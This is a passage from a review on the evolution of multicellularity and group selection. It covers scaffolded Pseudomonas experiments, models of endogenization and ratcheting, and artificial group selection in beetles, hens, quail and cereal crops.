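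The lineages with a disabled switch in large vials faced two problems at once, and all of them would have died out by the third cycle without a mutation that arose in the second. The mutation was in *mutL*, another gene in the same DNA repair system, and every lineage alive at the end descended from the one that carried it. When Doulcier and colleagues reversed the mutation, most of the advantage disappeared. It had mainly helped smooth cells give rise to mat-formers again.

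Selection between lineages thus led to a fault in DNA repair a second time, which makes it seem less likely that the first switch arose by chance. But the two cases are not fully independent, because the strain with the disabled switch still carried the other mutations that line 17 had accumulated.

Chance explains much of the rest, because a lineage can spread just by being alive when its neighbours die. In standard vials with the switch disabled, one lineage was the only survivor of its block in the fifth cycle. It filled all eight places in the next cycle and had 11 surviving descendants at the end. Yet tests found no convincing evidence that these descendants were better at completing the cycle than the original strain.

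The lineages with a working switch in standard vials had the best start, but they became worse at completing the cycle after the third round. Doulcier and colleagues think this happened because few of them died, which left few vacancies to fill. Selection between lineages was therefore weak, while selection among the cells within each lineage continued. If so, the selection that keeps groups reliable weakens as they become reliable.

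In *Bacterial collectives*, Rodríguez Sánchez (2026) tested the effect of lineage deaths by varying their frequency and cause. More deaths sped up adaptation, but a high death rate was not essential, because selection for persistence was enough to improve the traits needed for the life cycle.

### A more precise switch

A faulty repair gene is a crude way to make a switch because it raises the mutation rate throughout the genome, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) asked whether selection between lineages could produce a more precise switch. They ran a similar cycle for three years with four sets of eight lineages. A single colony founded every phase, and a lineage survived if it produced the required cell type in time.

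One set died out. In two others, lineages with faulty DNA repair took over, with mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the genome. The fourth set went through 80 changes of type without a genome-wide rise in mutation rate. Its lineages came to rely on one gene, *pflu0185*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down cyclic-di-GMP. Disabling this gene therefore turns a smooth cell into a mat-former, the opposite of the effect of disabling *wspR*.

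The new switch was a sequence of seven letters, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so a second copy of the sequence disables the gene. Losing that copy restores it, and so does gaining two more, since the three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are prone to copying errors, so each added copy makes further changes more likely. With six copies, the gene mutated in this way about 10,000 times more often than in the ancestor. As lineages came to use this switch, the share that died at each change of type fell from 26% to 10%.

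Before the repeat became important, *pflu0185* had already gained 24 mutations. Natural selection has no foresight, so each had spread because it produced the cell type favoured at the time, not because it would help later. Some disabled or weakened the enzyme, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as in the ancestor. Heavily read genes are more prone to copying errors, so this history happened to make the repeat more likely to expand. Lineages with other histories failed more often at the next change and were replaced by copies of those that had succeeded.

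Barnett and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They started 32 lineages from a strain with two copies of the sequence, reduced the population size 30-fold and required a change of type every day. Most lineages made the first change by losing the second copy, and all of these died the next day. Those that had gained copies survived, and by the end the lineages had an average of eight extra copies and as many as 16.

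This is good evidence that selection between lineages can build a complex trait in many small steps, although such a switch evolved in only one of the four sets. Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime "contrived" and expect such strict conditions to be rare in nature. The best natural parallel is probably disease-causing bacteria. Many of them have similar repeats in genes that affect how the immune system recognises them, and they must change repeatedly to survive in their hosts.

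### What the experimenters still do

In all these experiments, people perform the steps that make a mat reproduce. They break it up, separate smooth cells from mat-formers, choose the founders, keep lineages apart and replace any that die. Smooth cells also depend on this help to act as a germ line. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues discarded those cells, the same bacteria evolved to produce fewer of them. The switches change how reliably a lineage produces the next cell type, but people still have to move the cells to a new vial.

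The method also limits what can evolve. The experimenters identify cell types by how their colonies look on agar, where conditions differ from those in the vial. A cell that made cellulose only when it needed oxygen might look the same on the plate in both phases, and its lineage would then count as dead. Doulcier and colleagues accept that this leaves almost no chance of evolving the kind of control found in animals and plants, whose cells take on different roles by turning genes on and off, usually without mutating.

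Summers (2023) removed this obstacle in *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle*. A lineage had to form a mat in one phase and disperse by swimming in the other, whatever its colonies looked like. Within five cycles, fewer lineages were dying out, and some had evolved to change type in response to their surroundings, without a new mutation each time. Some lineages also became more successful without losing cell fitness, so they escaped the trade-off seen in the 2014 experiment. But they still relied on a person to move their cells between vials.

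## Do group traits survive when the outside support is removed?

The experimenters kept the scaffold in place throughout these bacterial experiments, so the results don't show whether the new traits would last without it. *Endogenization* is the evolution of internal mechanisms that keep a group trait stable after the scaffold is gone. Bourrat and colleagues give the example of cells that evolve a matrix, a material outside the cells that holds them together without a patch. A group that lacks such a mechanism cannot live without the scaffold, but whether it needs one to count as an individual is a separate question.

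Black and colleagues' patch model contains nothing of the kind. Slow growth wins there only because cells cannot reach a new patch until the next dispersal. If they could move whenever they divided, fast growers would settle in new patches before their own food ran out, and would also invade the patches of slow growers and displace them. Bourrat expects that fast growers would soon take over and might exhaust every patch. Selfish mutants would also displace the altruistic microbes that Jones and colleagues simulated if the food supply rose sharply, even with the rest of the scaffold in place.

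### One gene with several effects

Bourrat's 2022 model adds a gene that affects three traits at once. Cells with a low value grow slowly, tend to stay in their patch and resist invasion by newcomers, while cells with a high value do the opposite. A glue that takes resources to make, such as the cellulose in the bacterial mats, could link the three traits in this way.

The gene's value is the cell's growth rate, which ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1 at the start. The cells live on a grid of 200 patches. If a group outgrows its maximum size, or its food becomes too old, all its cells die and the patch refills. At regular intervals, a group can send out a *propagule*, a single cell that founds a new group in a neighboring patch. Only cells with a growth rate below 0.5 can become propagules.

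Bourrat tried eight intervals between propagules, from 3 to 10 cell generations, and nine maximum group sizes, from 4 to 20 cells. Each of the 72 combinations ran for 30,000 cell generations under three regimes:

| Regime | When cells can change patches | Average growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Whenever they divide | Close to 2 in every combination |
| Permanent scaffold | Only as propagules | Below 0.3 in most combinations |
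| Scaffold for 1,500 generations | Only as propagules at first, then whenever they divide | Below 0.5 in some combinations, much higher in others |

Slow growth outlasted the scaffold if propagules were frequent and groups were small. With a maximum group size of 12, fast growth returned before the end of the run when propagules were 10 generations apart, and growth was still speeding up at the end when they were 9 generations apart. A few combinations of group size and propagule interval were not viable with a scaffold, because small groups used up their food before they could send out a propagule.

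After the scaffold is gone, a cell's descendants can reach new patches by leaving on their own or by staying until the group sends out a propagule. A slightly faster-growing mutant is only slightly more likely to leave, but it brings the group closer to exhausting its food. Staying is therefore the better strategy as long as propagules are frequent. Faster growth becomes an advantage again when groups send propagules too rarely, and when groups are large, because over-exploitation then does less harm.

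This result depends on small mutations. Each one changes the growth rate by 1% of the maximum, or 0.02. A cell with a growth rate of 0.5 is 25 mutations away from the starting average of 1, and selection removes the first of these mutants. Bourrat acknowledges that a single mutation causing the whole change would destroy the collectives. Such large changes are common in *Pseudomonas*, where one mutation can stop a cell from making cellulose. Collectives might survive if they evolved a way to eliminate such mutants, but Bourrat did not model this.

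### Crossing a fitness valley

In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2024), Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues worked out general conditions for a trait to last. In their model, a patch starts with R units of food. Each time a particle eats a unit, it either duplicates, with probability p, or leaves to found a group in an empty patch. When the food runs out, any particles still in the patch die and the patch refills with food.

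Suppose a particle's genes fix p at a constant value. If p is 0, every founder leaves at once, so each group founds only one other. If p is 1, the particles multiply until they starve, and none leaves. The best value is in between, and it is higher when patches contain more food. Each amount of food R has only one optimum, so if R changes and then changes back, p does too.

For a trait to outlast its scaffold, three conditions must hold:

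1. Without the scaffold, both the old trait and the new one are stable, so selection removes small departures from either.
2. With the scaffold, the old trait is unstable, and selection moves the population towards the new one.
3. The scaffold lasts until the population is close enough to the new trait for selection to keep it there afterwards.

The first condition means that a *fitness valley* separates the two traits, so intermediate forms do worse than either. The scaffold removes the valley long enough for the population to cross. When the scaffold is gone, the valley returns and prevents the population from going back. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. It appears in Bourrat's model, where some populations that had once had a scaffold kept growing slowly under conditions in which populations that had never had one always evolved fast growth.

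Doulcier and colleagues found that a trait can meet all three conditions if particles sense whether they have company. A single number, θ, sets the probability of duplicating:

p = θ if the particle is alone

p = 1 − θ if it has company

At θ = 0.5, particles behave the same way whether they are alone or with others. At θ = 1, a lone particle always duplicates and a particle with company always leaves, so they are perfectly coordinated. Each propagule then uses two units of food, one for a birth and one for a departure, so a group sends out R/2 propagules. No strategy can do better, because every particle that leaves must be replaced for the group to continue.

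The table gives the average number of propagules per group, calculated from these rules.

| θ | Rich patches (R = 100) | Poor patches (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.67 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

In poor patches, each increase in θ helps. In rich patches, there is a valley around θ = 2/3. Its position follows from a short calculation for values of θ above 0.5. A lone particle duplicates θ/(1 − θ) times on average before it leaves and the group ends. After each duplication, θ/(2θ − 1) particles leave on average before one is alone again. With the final departure, and assuming that the food doesn't run out first, the expected number of propagules is

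1 + θ² / [(1 − θ)(2θ − 1)]

which has its minimum of 5 at θ = 2/3.

The lower peak, at 0.41, exists because at that value particles that share a patch duplicate more often than they leave. Most founders leave their patch early, but about one group in six grows large and sends out nearly 40 propagules. This strategy needs plenty of food, so it does badly in poor patches.

Doulcier and colleagues simulated crossing the valley. They started with θ = 0.5 in rich patches, and the population settled at about 0.41. When they cut the food from 100 units to 20, θ rose towards 1. After they restored the food, populations that had crossed the valley stayed coordinated, and the others returned to 0.41. Scaffolds of intermediate length worked only some of the time, because mutations arise at random.

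### Goldilocks zones

Particles can also lose a scaffold by leaving the place that provides it. Doulcier and colleagues simulated 980 patches arranged from rich (R = 100) to poor (R = 2), with movement only between patches of equal or neighbouring richness. Uncoordinated particles placed in the richest patches quickly spread to all but the poorest, where groups were too small to last.

In patches with more than about 39 units of food, the particles evolved towards θ = 0.41. In poorer patches there was no fitness valley, and the particles became coordinated. These coordinated particles then spread back into the rich patches and displaced the original type, because they had no valley to cross and a group of them sent out about six times as many propagules as a group of residents.

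Doulcier and colleagues call the region where coordination can evolve a "Goldilocks zone". Collectives that evolve in this zone can live far outside it, so the zone can be small, and rare scaffolds are less of a problem for the hypothesis. For example, hydrothermal vents cover little of the ocean floor, but cells that originated there could still have colonised the planet.

### How much do the models build in?

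The two models remove different parts of the scaffold, and neither removes all of it. Bourrat lets cells migrate whenever they divide, but keeps the patches and the regular opportunities to send out propagules. Doulcier and colleagues only restore the original amount of food. Propagules in their model can still enter only empty patches, so every group still starts from a single founder. Doulcier and colleagues note that migration into occupied patches could make both scaffolding and endogenization harder. Unlike cells with a matrix, the particles in both models do not produce their own boundary.

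The collectives in the second model are also very small. Perfectly coordinated groups never have more than two particles. Under less strict assumptions, groups reached about four particles on average, but the hysteresis tended to disappear as they grew. The model therefore supports the claim that endogenization is possible in principle, but it is weaker evidence that endogenization could stabilise a body of thousands of cells.

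A more serious weakness is that the density-sensing model links two traits, with one number controlling what a particle does alone and what it does in company. At θ = 0.41, a lone particle leaves 59% of the time and abandons whatever food remains. If separate genes controlled the two behaviours, mutations that only made lone particles stay would gradually raise the number of propagules in rich patches from 8.6 to about 40. Mutations that made particles leave more often in company would then raise it to 50. Every step is an improvement, so coordination could evolve in rich patches without a scaffold.

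The valley and the need for a scaffold therefore come from the assumption that a mutation must change both behaviours at once. Doulcier and colleagues chose a single trait for illustration and say their approach works with any number of traits. Real genes often have several effects, so similar valleys may be common. But whether one exists depends on the organism's genetics as well as its environment.

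Bourrat's result also depends on a genetic link in which any mutation that makes a cell more likely to leave also makes it grow faster. This link alone does not produce slow growth, since fast growth always won without a scaffold. But the simulations do not test whether slow growth would last if the two traits could evolve separately.

### Mutations that make it costly to go back

Group traits can also become stable because the cells themselves change. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells acquire traits that help them in a group but would harm them if they lived alone. They argued that these traits act like a ratchet, making it harder for cells to return to living alone. A possible example is the high rate of programmed cell death that evolved repeatedly in clusters of yeast. It may keep clusters small enough for nutrients to reach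 their cells, but it presumably harms a cell living alone.

Without a ratchet, single cells can have a large advantage when conditions change. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) cite experiments in which clustered yeast had 10% lower fitness than single cells once selection for fast settling stopped. Mat-forming *Pseudomonas* had 20% lower fitness than its ancestor when cells did not need to reach the surface.

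Libby and colleagues simulated two types of cell, group cells and single cells, in an environment that favoured first one and then the other. A mutation that improves group cells by s in their own environment improves them by s/5 in the other. A ratcheting mutation also makes any descendant that becomes single again worse by s. When the environment favours single cells, each ratcheting mutation therefore reduces the advantage of returning to single life by 1.2s, while an ordinary one reduces it by only 0.2s.

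The average s in the simulations was about 0.029. Three average ratcheting mutations are therefore enough to cancel an initial advantage of 0.1, but an advantage of 0.5 requires about 15. Consistent with this, when the advantage was 0.1, populations that had spent longer in the environment favouring groups took longer to revert, but when it was 0.5, ratchets made no difference in the time available.

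A second kind of ratchet makes mutations back to single life rarer. When the environment always favoured groups, the probability that a cell changed type at each division evolved from 0.1 to about 0.001. The two kinds reinforce each other. When the environment alternated every ten generations and both types had equal advantages, the best switching probability was about 0.2. Once a ratchet of the first kind had made group life better on average, it fell below one in a million.

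Bourrat objects that populations in this model always revert in the end. Populations did revert in many simulations, but in some, single cells lost their advantage completely and group cells were still present when the simulations ended after 300 rounds. A bigger limitation is that the model has no groups, only cells with the fitness that Libby and colleagues assigned to group members. They also assumed that mutations that help group cells harm single cells, and acknowledge that only experiments can determine how common such mutations are.

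Ratchets can also be harmful when a life cycle depends on returning to single cells. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as single cells and gathers into a multicellular slug when food runs out, but it depends on single cells to colonise new places. The bacterial life cycle in the previous section also needs both forms, and the switches that evolved there made changes between them more frequent.

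### Can particles build their own scaffold?

The number of founders in a group can depend on the particles' own traits rather than being fixed by the environment, as when an insect colony accepts one queen or several. In *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) modelled individuals with two genes, one for whether they cooperated and one for their preferred number of founders, from 1 to 40. Groups formed, reproduced for five generations and dispersed into a common pool, as in the haystack model.

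The population started with groups of 20 founders and no cooperators. It ended with nearly everyone cooperating in groups that had close to one founder. Cooperation spread more easily in small groups, so individuals with the gene for small groups increasingly carried the gene for cooperation too, and the small-group gene benefited from this association. When the modellers broke the association by drawing behaviour at random from the whole population, neither gene spread.

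But the preferred group size did not shrink gradually. With more than six founders, a slightly smaller group had no more cooperation than a slightly larger one, so the preferred size drifted at random until mutants that preferred very small groups happened to appear and took over. Powers and colleagues suspect that such a takeover might never happen in a population that starts with much larger groups. The takeover was easier when cooperators had an advantage while rare, because some cooperation then survived even in large groups.

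Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015) generalise the idea in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They use *social niche construction* to mean organisms changing the conditions of their own social evolution. Suppose that two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves its partner with −0.5. Defection is then always better. If each individual instead meets its own type with probability α and a random partner otherwise, the last two payoffs effectively become 1.5(1 − α) and −0.5 + 1.5α. Cooperation is always better once α is above 1/3. Starting each group from one cell raises α to nearly 1.

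Ryan and colleagues argue that selection on particles can start selection on collectives as a side effect. A trait such as a narrow bottleneck spreads because it benefits the particles that carry it, but it also gives collectives the uniformity and group heritability that selection between collectives requires.

This could explain how organisms came to control a bottleneck that the environment once imposed. It still requires outside structure, though, because the 2011 model starts with individuals that already live in groups and disperse together. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that cells might build the patches too, though they have not yet modelled this. Waste that piled up around a food source could trap the cells inside it and form a boundary that would later act as a scaffold.

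### What would a direct test look like?

To test for endogenization, an experiment would have to remove the scaffold and then run long enough for mutants to take over. A trait that lasts for a few generations may persist only because the mutation that would displace it hasn't arisen yet. For the bacterial mats, researchers could replace the separate vials with one large vessel containing many surfaces where mats could form. Cells could then swim between mats, and nobody would choose founders or replace dead lineages.

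The experiment would need populations that share an ancestor but differ in how long they evolved under a scaffold, including some that never had one. All of them would then live in the large vessel. If endogenization had occurred, populations scaffolded for long enough would keep the group trait indefinitely, while the others would not evolve it. If every population evolved the trait, the scaffold was unnecessary.

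If every population lost the group trait, the cause would be less clear. Doulcier and colleagues point out that the scaffold may not have lasted long enough for the populations to cross the valley, or there may have been no valley. Longer scaffolding would test the first explanation, and trying many patch sizes and dispersal patterns would test the second.

Researchers should also add a few fast-growing single cells to the populations that kept the trait, because a trait that is stable against small mutations may not be stable against large ones. To identify a ratchet, they could put the suspected mutation into both group-forming and single-living strains, as Libby and colleagues proposed. A ratcheting mutation would help the group-forming strain and harm the single-living strain when each competes with otherwise identical cells.

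## What does breeding whole groups do to insects, hens and crops?

A breeder can do much of what patches and tides do: keep groups separate, set when new groups begin, and determine which groups leave descendants. The main difference is that the breeder also chooses which trait to select for. In *artificial group selection*, a breeder chooses whole groups as parents of the next generation based on a trait of the group. Experimenters can use this method to test directly whether selection between groups can change a population, by choosing groups by the trait in one line and ignoring the trait in another.

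### Beetles in flour

The biologist Michael Wade published the first such experiment in 1976 and 1977. Its subject was the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, which lives in the flour it eats and also eats the eggs and pupae of its own species. Wade started each group with 16 adults in a vial of flour and counted the adults 37 days later, long enough for a new generation to mature. Each treatment had 48 groups, and the treatments differed only in which groups supplied the next founders:

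- In the high line, Wade split the largest group into as many new groups of 16 as it would fill, then split the next largest, and so on until there were 48 again.
- In the low line, he did the same but started with the smallest group.
- In the random line, he chose the parent groups by chance.
- In the line without group selection, every group founded exactly one new group.

After nine rounds of selection, groups in the high line averaged 178 beetles and groups in the low line averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Without group selection, the average fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection between groups therefore kept the high line near its starting size rather than enlarging it, while selection among the beetles inside each vial reduced numbers elsewhere. Cannibalism probably explains part of that decline. A beetle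 that eats eggs gains a meal and removes rivals of its own young, but a vial full of such beetles produces few adults.

*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, including Wade's, all of which found a significant response. Eight of the twelve used flour beetles, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears, and experimenters may also be less likely to publish failures.

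One of the others was Goodnight's own experiment with thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Each treatment had nine groups of 16 plants. Group selection kept the three groups with the largest or smallest average leaf area, and individual selection kept the eight plants with the largest or smallest leaves within each group. Goodnight also included random choice at each level and tested every combination. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports that leaf area responded to group selection but not to individual selection. According to *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), choosing individual plants with large leaves even produced plants with smaller ones. Similarly, choosing individual beetles that tended to leave their group produced lines that left less often. A plausible explanation for the cress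 is that a plant can have large leaves partly because it stunts its neighbours, and its offspring then stunt one another.

### Taking a beetle community apart

Goodnight later selected among communities of two species, *T. castaneum* and its close relative *T. confusum*. The four traits under selection were the population size and emigration rate of each species. He selected each trait upwards and downwards, which gave eight treatments with two replicates each, and the communities responded to selection on all four traits.

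Goodnight then separated the species to find the source of the response. When each species lived alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration rate returned but the differences in population size did not. The differences in emigration rate therefore depended on the presence of the other species, whatever its ancestry, while those in population size depended on pairing the two strains that had evolved together.

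A breeder who picked individual beetles could not have selected for that match, because it is not a property of any one beetle. This is the best evidence from these experiments that selection on groups can act on inherited differences that selection on individuals cannot.

### Hens that stop killing each other

Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to breed this problem out of White Leghorns. He housed the daughters of each rooster together in cages of nine, and selected or rejected each family as a whole. He kept an unselected control line in single-hen cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the results.

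| Group-selected hens, over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. The rate of laying rose more steadily, by about 4% per generation, and egg weight didn't change. Longer survival accounts for well over half of the extra eggs, since hens that lived for 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs even at the old rate.

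By generation 6, mortality among the selected hens in shared cages was no higher than among control hens caged alone (9.1%). Muir concluded that beak-trimming would not reduce the selected hens' mortality further.

But the control hens had no cage-mates, so they can't show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years. Cannibalism is very sensitive to conditions. In later work by Ellen and colleagues, survival differed by 20% between two locations for birds of the same generation, and by 18% between batches hatched in different weeks. A comparison in the seventh generation avoids the problem, because the selected line, the control line and a commercial line all lived in shared cages. The selected hens had significantly better plumage than both of the others, which suggests less pecking, and about the same body weight.

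Muir's 1996 experiment compared hens bred by choosing the best cages with unselected birds. People sometimes retell it as a comparison with choosing the best individual hens, but the case against that method rests on theory and on later experiments with quail.

### Direct and social effects

Standard breeding theory treats an animal's trait as the result of its own genes and its environment. In *Multilevel selection 1*, Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk observed that this theory cannot explain why some traits fail to respond to selection among individuals. The standard theory omits each animal's effect on its neighbours, which the geneticist Bruce Griffing had added to breeding theory in 1967.

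Suppose that n hens share a cage. The *phenotype* of hen i, meaning the trait as a breeder measures it, is

P_i = D_i + (sum of S_j over the n − 1 cage-mates) + E_i

D is a hen's *direct genetic effect* on its own trait, S is its *social genetic effect* on the trait of each cage-mate, and E covers everything that isn't inherited. If the trait is days survived, a hen with a high D tends to live longer, and a hen with a very negative S shortens the lives of its cage-mates.

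A hen's genes affect one bird through D and n − 1 birds through S, so their total effect on the population is

T_i = D_i + (n − 1)S_i

The breeder wants to raise T but can only measure P. Selection on any measurement changes T in proportion to the covariance between the two. If the cage-mates are unrelated, their S values have nothing to do with hen i's genes, and the covariance between P and T is

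V(D) + (n − 1)C(D,S)

where V(D) is the variance of the direct effects and C(D,S) is their covariance with the social effects. If hens that live long tend to do so at the expense of others, C(D,S) is negative. With enough cage-mates, the whole expression can be negative too, and choosing the longest-lived hens then shortens lives in the next generation.

Selection on whole cages works differently. Adding up the phenotypes in a cage counts every hen's D once and every hen's S n − 1 times, so the inherited part of the cage total is just the sum of the T values. The response is therefore proportional to the variance of T:

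V(D) + 2(n − 1)C(D,S) + (n − 1)²V(S)

A variance cannot be negative, so selection on cages cannot move the trait in the wrong direction on average. For example, if n = 4, V(D) = 1, C(D,S) = −0.4 and V(S) = 0.25, individual selection gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and group selection gives 1 − 2.4 + 2.25 = 0.85. The signs of these results matter more than their sizes, because the actual responses also depend on how much the measurements vary and how strictly the breeder selects.

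The result changes if cage-mates are related. With relatedness r, the expression for individual selection becomes r × 0.85 + (1 − r) × (−0.2), which is positive once r exceeds about 0.19. Half-sisters (r = 0.25) are related closely enough to make it positive. A hen that lives with relatives experiences, on average, some of the effects of its own social genes, because its relatives share them, so its phenotype partly reflects those effects.

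Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from real hens to predict the gain in survival, in days per generation, for parents that score one standard deviation above average:

| Cage-mates | Crossbred: choose hens | Crossbred: choose cages | Purebred: choose hens | Purebred: choose cages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Half-sisters | 0.0 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| Full sisters | 8.1 | 24.1 | 15.5 | 22.1 |

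For the purebred hens, whose direct and social effects did not conflict, choosing cages of unrelated birds has no advantage over choosing individual birds. Group selection helps most when individuals succeed at their neighbours' expense, so breeders need to measure whether they do. In mink, selecting individuals with few bite marks should reduce biting, because animals that bite more also receive more bites.

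### Quail as a test

Two experiments on Japanese quail tested the theory more directly. In the first, Muir kept birds in groups of 16 and bred for body weight at six weeks. Muir selected one line on estimates of each bird's total effect, T, and the other on only the direct effect, D. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that over 23 hatches, or about six generations, the T line gained 0.52 g per hatch, while the D line gained nothing and its deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. Selection on D had made the birds' social effects worse, which cancelled the direct gain.

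The second experiment, in *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL*, used the same selection method on two sets of birds, one housed with relatives and the other in random groups. Birds housed with relatives gained 1.30 g per hatch, while those in random groups gained 0.13 g. Mortality was also lower in the family groups, at 6.6% against 8.5%. As the theory predicts, housing relatives together was enough to get this benefit without estimating social effects separately.

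Results under commercial conditions have been more modest. For six generations, Ellen and colleagues selected laying hens by how well their relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations where they compared a high-survival line with a low-survival line, the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer. Compared with unselected controls, it lived 13 and 19 days longer in two generations but 12 days less in another. One difficulty was that a hen's lifespan becomes known only late in life, and the company had to choose breeding birds long before then.

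### Competitive plants and field yield

Cereals face a similar conflict. Plants in a dense field compete for light, water and nutrients. A plant that grows taller or puts out more roots takes a larger share from its neighbours, but it has less left for seeds. If every plant does this, none gains a larger share, and the field yields less grain than if they had all stayed shorter and grown fewer roots. But a plant that grows this way among competitive neighbours does worst of all, so natural selection usually favours the competitors.

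Conventional breeding can make this worse because breeders first pick the best single plants and give the yield of whole plots much weight only later. In 1968 the agronomist Colin Donald proposed breeding a deliberately uncompetitive wheat with short stems, upright leaves and few side shoots. Breeders were lukewarm because they associated weak competitors with weak plants. But they moved partway towards Donald's design during the Green Revolution, when they bred short varieties to stop heavily fertilised crops from falling over.

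Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, applied group selection to oats and barley in Estonia. They began with 18 crosses of modern oat varieties and 20 of barley, and for each species kept the cross whose plot produced the most protein. They sowed ten plots of each (eight in later generations) at 700 seeds per square metre, instead of the recommended 500, to increase contact between plants. They pooled all the seed from the plot with the highest protein yield to sow the next generation. They fitted eight generations into four years by growing the plants in a greenhouse in winter and in the field in summer.

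Field yields of grain and protein were higher at the end of the experiment than in the first summer, though the gains may have been levelling off. Root mass fell in both species. Straw mass rose, and the plants became sturdier, with less height per unit of straw. This is roughly what one would expect if the plants had become less competitive below ground, but the researchers sampled only the topsoil, so they could not tell whether rooting depth had changed.

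It is much less clear that group selection caused any of this. The experiment had no control line in which a random plot supplied the next generation, and none in which the researchers chose individual plants. Vain and colleagues say that without such controls they cannot separate the effects of group selection from other genetic changes that follow a cross. Instead, they compared each summer's plots with three commercial varieties growing nearby. Barley improved relative to these varieties, but oats did not. The commercial plots were also sown less densely than the experimental ones. In the greenhouse, yields fell over the generations.

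The statistics are also weaker than they look. The model of yield has four coefficients: a baseline, a linear trend, a curve and an effect of rainfall. The data cover only four field seasons, and rainfall was the same for every plot within a season. Four such coefficients can normally match any four seasonal averages exactly, so the model cannot separate the effect of selection from that of weather, however small its P values.

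A more basic problem is that the plots can hardly have differed genetically. All the plots in a generation were sown from the same stock of seed, with 1,400 seeds in each two-square-metre plot. If half the seeds in the stock carried a particular gene variant, its share in a plot would typically differ from 50% by only about 1.3 percentage points. Choosing the best plot would then mostly mean choosing the best patch of soil. Wade's beetle experiment avoided this problem because each new group came from a single parent group and had only 16 founders.

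Vain and colleagues recommend that future experiments start each group with close relatives, such as the offspring of one mother plant. Plots would then differ from one another, and the plants within them would compete mainly with their siblings. For now, the theory and experiments with cress support group selection in crops more than this trial does.

### Why did the critics expect less?

Responses to selection between groups in experiments were often far larger than classical models would suggest. Lewontin expected such selection to be weak and slow, and detailed mathematical models led to the same conclusion, according to a lecture from the University of Utah.

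Goodnight describes two explanations that Wade offered in 1978. Early models assumed that members of the chosen groups mixed in a common pool, from which new groups formed at random. Wade instead kept each group's descendants together, so differences between groups could build up over generations. The models also assumed that the effects of genes simply add up. In the beetles, a gene's effect probably depended on other genes, both in the same beetle and in its neighbours, and the experiment with two species later supported this.

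Both explanations fit the evidence, but neither shows that the critics were wrong about nature. The experimenters prevented migration, kept groups small and removed every group they did not choose. The quail paper says that group selection works best under much the same conditions, and that most biologists think these rarely occur together in the wild. The critics' models underestimated how well group selection works when someone imposes those conditions.

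Field evidence is harder to interpret. In a study of jewelweed that Goodnight describes, biologists measured how each plant's success related to its own traits and to those of neighbours within 25 centimetres. Unlike the covariance between groups in Price's equation, this method, *contextual analysis*, can detect an effect of the group beyond that of the individual. For one type of flower, selection on individuals and selection through neighbours were about equally strong and worked in opposite directions. But the study measured selection within a single generation, so it does not show that the plants evolved in response.

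### Is this just kin selection?

Each of Muir's cages held a family, so choosing the best cage meant choosing the best family. Animal breeders had selected families long before anyone debated group selection. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* quotes Richard Dawkins complaining about people who scatter the term "around like confetti" over what is plainly kin selection. His complaint fairly applies to the hens, because a hen that does not peck its half-sisters helps birds that carry many of the same genes, and relatedness appears explicitly in the formulas for the response to selection.

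The beetle groups are a less obvious case, because Wade did not build them from families. But each group descended from one parent group, so its members became more closely related over time, and a kin selectionist can count that as relatedness. Goodnight goes further and argues that the r in Hamilton's rule stands for the share of variation that lies between groups, and that relatedness is only one thing that increases it. Shared diseases, learned behaviour and a shared local environment can also increase it.

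The two-species communities are the hardest to describe as ordinary kin selection, because a beetle of one species has no kin in the other. A broader, statistical definition of relatedness might still cover them, because selection had matched the two strains to each other. Under that definition, the disagreement is mostly about words. Either description would lead a breeder to house relatives together and judge them by how the group does.

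### What it costs

Selecting groups takes many organisms because a whole group provides only one measurement. Goodnight grew 144 cress plants to compare nine groups. Comparing ten plots of oats took about 14,000 seeds in each early generation. Group selection can also be slow, since a trait like survival takes most of a year to measure in hens.

Choosing whole families also raises the rate of inbreeding, so breeders have to limit how many parents come from the same family, which slows progress. Ellen and colleagues report that estimating direct and social effects separately requires some 250 to 500 groups, preferably with two families in each. Pig farmers make this harder by regrouping animals as they grow. Dairy cattle and broiler chickens often live in one large group per farm, and researchers have not yet been able to estimate social effects for them.

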